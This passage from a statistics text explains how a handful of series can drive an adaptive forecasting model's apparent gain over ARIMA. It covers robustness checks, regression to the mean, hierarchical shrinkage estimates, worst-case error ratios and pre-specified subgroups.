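### Showing where the gain comes from

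A plot of the sorted relative errors on a logarithmic scale makes the pattern visible at once, with three points far below 1 and 17 close to it. The cumulative contribution puts a number on it. With the products sorted from the smallest relative error to the largest, the share of the total log gain that the first $k$ supply is

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln r_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln r_{(i)}}$$

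The table shows this share next to two ways of leaving products out.

| Number of products, $k$ | Share of the gain from the best $k$ | Geometric mean without the best $k$ | Geometric mean without the best $k$ and the worst $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.927 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.969 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 101% | 1.001 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 105% | 1.008 | 0.992 |

The share passes 100% because the list also contains losses. The 11 wins supply 112% of the net gain, and the nine losses subtract 12%.

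The gain depends on three products, but this shows only when all three are left out together. Leaving out one series at a time, the only check many analysts run, gives geometric means between 0.866 and 0.927, which makes the gain look fairly secure.

The last column contains trimmed means, which drop the same number of products from each end of the list. They approach the median of 0.99 as the trimming increases. A trimmed mean is less sensitive to extreme products, but when the gains are as lopsided as these, it describes the middle of the list rather than the average gain.

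The display should use the same average as the headline. A product that dominates the geometric mean may hardly affect total cost, and the product with the highest sales may do the opposite. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows how much such a choice can change a method's ranking, using 67 months of data on 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. The forecasting method already in use ranked second of 19 on the market total but 23rd of 25 on individual customers.

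### Why removing only the best series is not an estimate

Removing the best results lowers any average, including one that reflects a real gain, so the 1.001 doesn't show that the true gain is zero. Suppose the log gains of 20 products follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Without the best three, the average falls to about 0.004 in a typical sample, even though no product is unusual. If the two models were equally good, removing the best three would make ARIMA look about 2.6% better.

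Testing more series does not remove this problem. For example, suppose the log gains of 10,000 independent series are normally distributed with a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the mean is 0.003, so the mean gain is statistically significant (p = 0.008), even though all of the total gain comes from the best 100 series, or 1% of them.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, study this sensitivity in economics by looking for the smallest set of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. In an experiment on small loans with about 16,500 households in Mexico, access to credit appeared to lower business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household turned this into a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

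Trying every subset is rarely feasible, since there are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from 400. Broderick and colleagues instead give every observation a weight of one and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls. They sort these influence scores, add up the largest ones until the predicted result changes sign, and then rerun the analysis once without the selected observations. For the mean log relative error, the influence score of series $i$ is

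$$\psi_i = \frac{\ln r_i - \overline{\ln r}}{N}$$

The approximation works best when the removed share is small. The three products make up 15% of the company's list, and the scores predict a geometric mean of 0.981 without them, when the correct value is 1.001. An analyst relying on the scores would miss the reversal. For a simple average, the analyst can remove the series one at a time, starting with the best, and recalculate.

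The approximation is more useful when each recalculation requires fitting a model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. They confirmed each reversal by refitting the ranking, but the method can still miss other reversals.

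A result that depends on a few observations can still be right. Broderick and colleagues found such dependence even in simulated data where the statistical model was exactly right and there were no errors. They advise researchers to keep these results but to expect them to carry over less well to a somewhat different population. The products the company will add next year are such a population.

### A few bad extrapolations in 101 economic series

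A few series can also make an adaptive model look worse, as in the test by Ebrahim and colleagues on US macroeconomic data for 2025 and 2026. Each method received 240 months of untransformed data and forecast the next 18. These are the scaled errors of six of the ten methods:

| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
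| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.608 | 0.404 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

TimesFM-3's mean error is 12% higher than ARIMA's, but its median error is only 4% higher. Its predecessor, TimesFM-2.5, has the second-highest mean of all ten methods and the lowest median. TimesFM-3's total error over the 101 series is 6.8 higher than ARIMA's, and five series on which its error was 1.4 higher each would be enough to account for that difference.

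TimesFM-3's high mean comes from a few bad extrapolations, such as those of the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates. These rates move together, so the misses are probably closer to one independent error than to several. TimesFM-3 and ARIMA had almost identical average losses on probabilistic forecasts (0.242 and 0.241).

Leaving out the interest rates would make the two models look nearly equal, but it would repeat the earlier one-sided trimming, this time in favour of the adaptive model. A bank that forecasts interest rates cares most about these series.

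Individual series can distort probabilistic scores too. *fETSmcs* (2022) describes a method that selects the form of exponential smoothing based on a series' features. For some unusual series, the method selected models whose error variance grows with the level. These models produced very poor prediction intervals, which raised the average interval score.

### Finding the cause of a very large gain

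The log relative errors of the other 17 products have a standard deviation of 0.046. Noise of that size could not produce a log gain of 1.20 (a relative error of 0.30), so either the errors on the three products are much noisier or something specific to these products produced the gains.

| Possible cause | How it lowers the relative error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed ARIMA fit | The software leaves out seasonality, stops at poor parameter values or substitutes another forecast | Read the log and the chosen orders, compare with the seasonal naive forecast, and refit in other software |
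| Tiny denominator | ARIMA misses by 1 unit and the adaptive model by 0.3, on sales of 5,000 | Look at both errors in the original units |
| Data error | A misplaced decimal point shortly before the origin throws off ARIMA but not the adaptive model | Trace extreme values to the original records, correct them and rerun both models |
| Leakage | The adaptive model trained on the test months or on closely related series | Repeat the comparison on months after its training data end |
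| Lucky call on a shared shock | The adaptive model happened to lean the right way before one event | List the loss differentials by date and leave out one period at a time |
| Structural break | The level of sales changed before the origin, and ARIMA kept missing in the same direction | Plot the series and look for similar gains after other breaks |

The checks should cover large losses as well as large gains. If the analyst corrects only the faults that favoured the adaptive model, the remaining faults will favour ARIMA.

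A failed fit is the easiest cause to rule out, and its effect can be large enough to explain the gain. The faulty exponential-smoothing routine, for example, had more than twice the error of another version. Repairing the ARIMA model may remove the whole gain. To check for leakage, an analyst can leave out all suspect cases together. Shchur and colleagues set aside Moirai-2.0, which had trained on too many of the tasks, and then dropped the ten tasks that at least one of the other models had trained on. The ranking of the remaining models did not change.

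A gain that comes from a data error is harder to judge. Ebrahim and colleagues added outliers to the histories of their simulated series but not to the outcomes. On the two seasonal processes, this lowered the ratio of TimesFM-3's error to ARIMA's by about 14% and 10%. Such tolerance of mistakes is useful if the company's sales records will continue to contain them, but if the mistake was a one-off, the gain will not recur.

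The company's gain is also concentrated in time. The quarterly averages in the dependence example sum to 67.6 percentage points, and 52.1 of those came from the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. Without these two quarters, the average gain falls from 8.45% to 2.6%. If the three products' gains also came from those quarters, they may reflect luck in two quarters or a spring pattern that ARIMA misses every year. The order and seasonal terms of the ARIMA models should help distinguish these explanations.

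A structural break alone seldom seems to produce a relative error as low as 0.30, although it is the explanation most favourable to the adaptive model. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series with a sudden jump in level, ten times the standard deviation of the noise and 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3's mean error on these series was between 11% lower and 1% higher than ARIMA's. ARIMA can follow a jump too, because a differenced model starts its forecast from the latest values. TimesFM-3 had a clearer advantage in its prediction intervals. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of the outcomes, because the jump inflated their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83–89%.

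### Why large gains shrink on new data

Even if the checks find no fault, the three gains will probably be smaller next year because of regression to the mean. Each estimated gain is the true gain plus some luck. The company noticed these products for their exceptional results, and products at the top of a list tend to have had good luck. In new data, the luck will be zero on average.

The effect can be large. Suppose 200 products have true log gains that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each gain is estimated with a standard error of 0.20. The 20 products with the largest estimates will show an average log gain of about 0.39, a 32% reduction in error, but their true gains will average only about 0.08.

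Choosing the best model after the test has the same effect as choosing the best series. *4Cast Lab* (2026) reports results from a forecasting application on 59 series from the M4 competition. At a horizon of 12 months, the best of ten models on the test data had a lower error than a simple benchmark on 68% of the series. The model that the application selected before the test, by cross-validation on earlier data, had a lower error than the benchmark on 36%. This selected model was significantly better than the benchmark on 8% of the series and significantly worse on 17%.

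Past success can even be almost useless for predicting later success. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined how well asset prices such as interest rates and share prices predict growth and inflation in seven countries, using data from 1959 to 1999. Some asset prices predicted well in some countries and periods, but an indicator's earlier success was largely unrelated to its later performance.

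### Shrinking an estimated gain

We can correct for regression to the mean if we know how much true gains vary between series. Let $y$ be the observed log gain on one series, $g$ the true gain and $e$ the estimation error, so that $y = g + e$. Suppose true gains have mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and the error is independent of them with standard deviation $s$. The covariance of $g$ and $y$ is then $\tau^2$, and the variance of $y$ is $\tau^2 + s^2$. The best linear prediction of $g$ from $y$ has the usual regression slope, covariance divided by variance:

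$$\hat g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,y$$

For an observed log gain of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, and true gains with a standard deviation of 0.10,

$$\hat g = \frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.20^2}\times 0.30 = 0.2\times 0.30 = 0.06$$

The observed 26% reduction in error becomes an expected reduction of about 6%. If both distributions are normal, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.089, and there is a 75% probability that the adaptive model is better than ARIMA on this series.

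The calculation comes from a hierarchical model, which has one level for the series and another for the collection:

$$y_i \sim N(g_i,\,s_i^2), \qquad g_i \sim N(\mu,\,\tau^2)$$

When the average gain $\mu$ is not zero, we shrink towards it:

$$\hat g_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(y_i-\mu)$$

With $\mu = 0.05$, the observed 0.30 becomes 0.10. Series with short or erratic test records have larger standard errors, so their estimates move further towards the average.

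Both $\mu$ and $\tau$ must be estimated from the data. A simple estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the observed gains minus their average squared standard error. If a large collection has a variance of 0.05 and an average squared standard error of 0.04, $\tau^2$ is 0.01, as in the example. A company with 20 products, three of them with extreme gains, can hardly estimate $\tau^2$ from its own data. It could use a value from earlier comparisons or show the result for several plausible values.

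*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to classification programs compared on many datasets. The paper proves that the shrunken estimates have a lower mean squared error than the raw ones, even when the repeated results on each dataset are correlated. Its model also gives the probability that one program will be better than another, worse than it or practically equal to it on a new dataset. A forecasting version would address the company's question about next year's products.

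Shrinkage corrects for luck that is specific to one series, but not for a shock that favoured the adaptive model on all products at once, because such a shock also raises the estimate of $\mu$. The estimates therefore remain uncertain because they depend on which dates were chosen.

### Where the normal assumption fails

A normal distribution of true gains makes very large ones practically impossible, so the formula shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. This is a poor description if most series have almost no gain and a few have a large one. Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.033 on nine products in ten and 0.30 on the tenth. The overall standard deviation is still 0.10, but the estimates change considerably:

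| Observed log gain, standard error 0.20 | Estimate with normal gains | Estimate with rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

When large gains are rare, an observed gain of 0.30 is most likely luck on an ordinary product. A gain of 1.20 is six standard errors from zero, so the product is almost certainly one of the exceptional ones, and most of its observed gain is probably real.

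*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) finds this pattern in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions, on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Most changes had tiny effects, and a few outliers accounted for a large share of the total improvement. Given the paper's distribution of true effects, a change whose adoption costs the equivalent of a 0.01% improvement should be adopted only if its estimated effect is at least 2.39 standard errors. At five times that cost, the threshold rises only to 3.61, because effects that pass the lower threshold are often large.

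Corani and colleagues allow for outlying datasets by drawing the true differences from a Student distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. They estimate how heavy the tails are from the data, but with few datasets the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For the three products, the choice of distribution matters more than the shrinkage formula, but 20 relative errors are too few to show which distribution fits best.

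The company can record the three chosen products, leave both models' settings unchanged, and compare only forecasts made from then on. The new average needs no correction for selection because the new errors weren't used to choose the products.

The drawback of a new test is the wait for its results. If the test has a standard error of 0.20 on each product and the products are independent, the average over three has a standard error of 0.115. The smallest detectable log gain is then 0.32, or a 28% reduction in error. The test would easily confirm gains as large as the original ones, but not a gain of 6%.

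A company that cannot wait could use the 2024 results to choose products and the 2025 results to measure their gains. Azevedo and colleagues describe a similar method for A/B tests, which randomly splits each experiment in two and uses one half to predict the other. With forecasts, splitting by date is safer than splitting randomly because the same shocks affect neighbouring months. Splitting leaves less data for choosing products, which makes the choice less reliable.

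### When rare large gains are the reason to switch

An adaptive model may be worth using even if it helps on only three products in 20. If every unit of error costs the same and ARIMA's average error is equal on all products, the adaptive model raises the cost on the other 17 by 0.2% and lowers it on the three by 58%. That is a small loss in return for a large gain, provided the three gains are real. The case is stronger when large errors are disproportionately expensive, as when a hospital runs out of a drug.

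Worst-case measures describe this protection. For each series, we divide a model's error by the lowest error of any model in the comparison, and then take the largest of these ratios:

$$R_j = \max_i \frac{E_{ij}}{\min_k E_{ik}}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the error of model $j$ on series $i$. For the 20 products, the adaptive model's worst ratio is 1.08 and ARIMA's is 1/0.30 = 3.33. The average gain and the worst case can favour different models. In Stock and Watson's 1994 comparison, for example, moderate adaptivity helped little on a typical series but prevented some bad failures.

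The maximum depends on one series, so a single failed fit can determine it. It also tends to rise as the collection gets larger. A high percentile is more stable. The next table gives both for the 36 simulated settings of Ebrahim and colleagues, where each ratio uses the mean error in a setting.

| Error relative to the best method | TimesFM-3 | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Median setting | 1.01 | 1.03 |
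| 90th percentile | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Worst setting | 1.31 | 2.22 |

The models differ far more in their worst setting than at the 90th percentile. Sampling error does not explain this, since the 95% intervals for the worst ratios, 1.28 to 1.36 and 2.07 to 2.38, do not overlap. Choosing the best method on the same data could have inflated the ratios, but when the researchers chose it on one half of the series and measured the ratio on the other, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.32. With randomly drawn parameters, it rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio for any classical method was between 2.09 and 2.32.

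All of these figures depend on which situations the test includes. In the 48-month simulations, TimesFM-3 failed badly on long series whose growth had levelled off. The series stayed near 200, but the model's average forecast fell to 128 by the last month. Its scaled error was 8.37, about 7.5 times the 1.11 of the best method, the seasonal naive forecast. ARIMA's was 2.51. The worst ratios to the best method given for this longer horizon leave out such series, but a company whose product sales level off would have to include them.

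### Subgroups chosen before and after the test

The company could use the adaptive model only for products likely to benefit. Two plausible groups are series with recent breaks, where old data can bias a model that adapts slowly, and series with short histories, where ARIMA has little data for estimating its parameters. The analyst should define both groups without looking at the forecast errors, for instance as series whose average sales changed by more than 30% in the year before the forecast origin, and series with fewer than 36 months of data.

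A group defined after the test needs much stronger evidence, because the best products can easily share a feature by chance. Suppose the company records ten unrelated yes-or-no attributes for each product, such as whether it is imported, and each attribute splits the 20 products evenly. The three best products have a 21% chance of matching on a given attribute and a 91% chance of matching on at least one of the ten, even if none of the attributes has anything to do with forecasting.

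Even when a group is defined in advance, the test should be of the difference between its gain and the gain on the other series. Suppose the gain is 6% on series with breaks, with a standard error of 2.5%, and 2% on the rest, with a standard error of 2%. Only the first gain is statistically significant. But the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.2 points, so the data do not show that breaks affect the gain.

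Predictions made in advance are informative because they can fail. Ebrahim and colleagues expected the classical methods to have their largest advantage on the shortest series whenever one of them matched the process that generated the data. The opposite happened, because 24 observations were often too few to select and estimate the right model. They also expected TimesFM-3 to beat every classical method on series with jumps, levelling growth or intermittent demand, and found only partial support. Their finding that TimesFM-3 led on M4 series cut to 24 months came from a later analysis without a significance test. It agrees with the simulations, so it is a good hypothesis to test in the next comparison.

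A real difference between subgroups can have several explanations. In a later analysis of series with similar length and predictability, TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was about 4–6% larger on processes that no classical model matches. TimesFM-3 may have learned such patterns from the artificial series in its training data, or ARIMA may simply be the wrong model for them. Ebrahim and colleagues could not separate these explanations, which would lead to different results for the company. If the advantage depends on familiar patterns, it may disappear on products whose sales change in ways absent from the training data.
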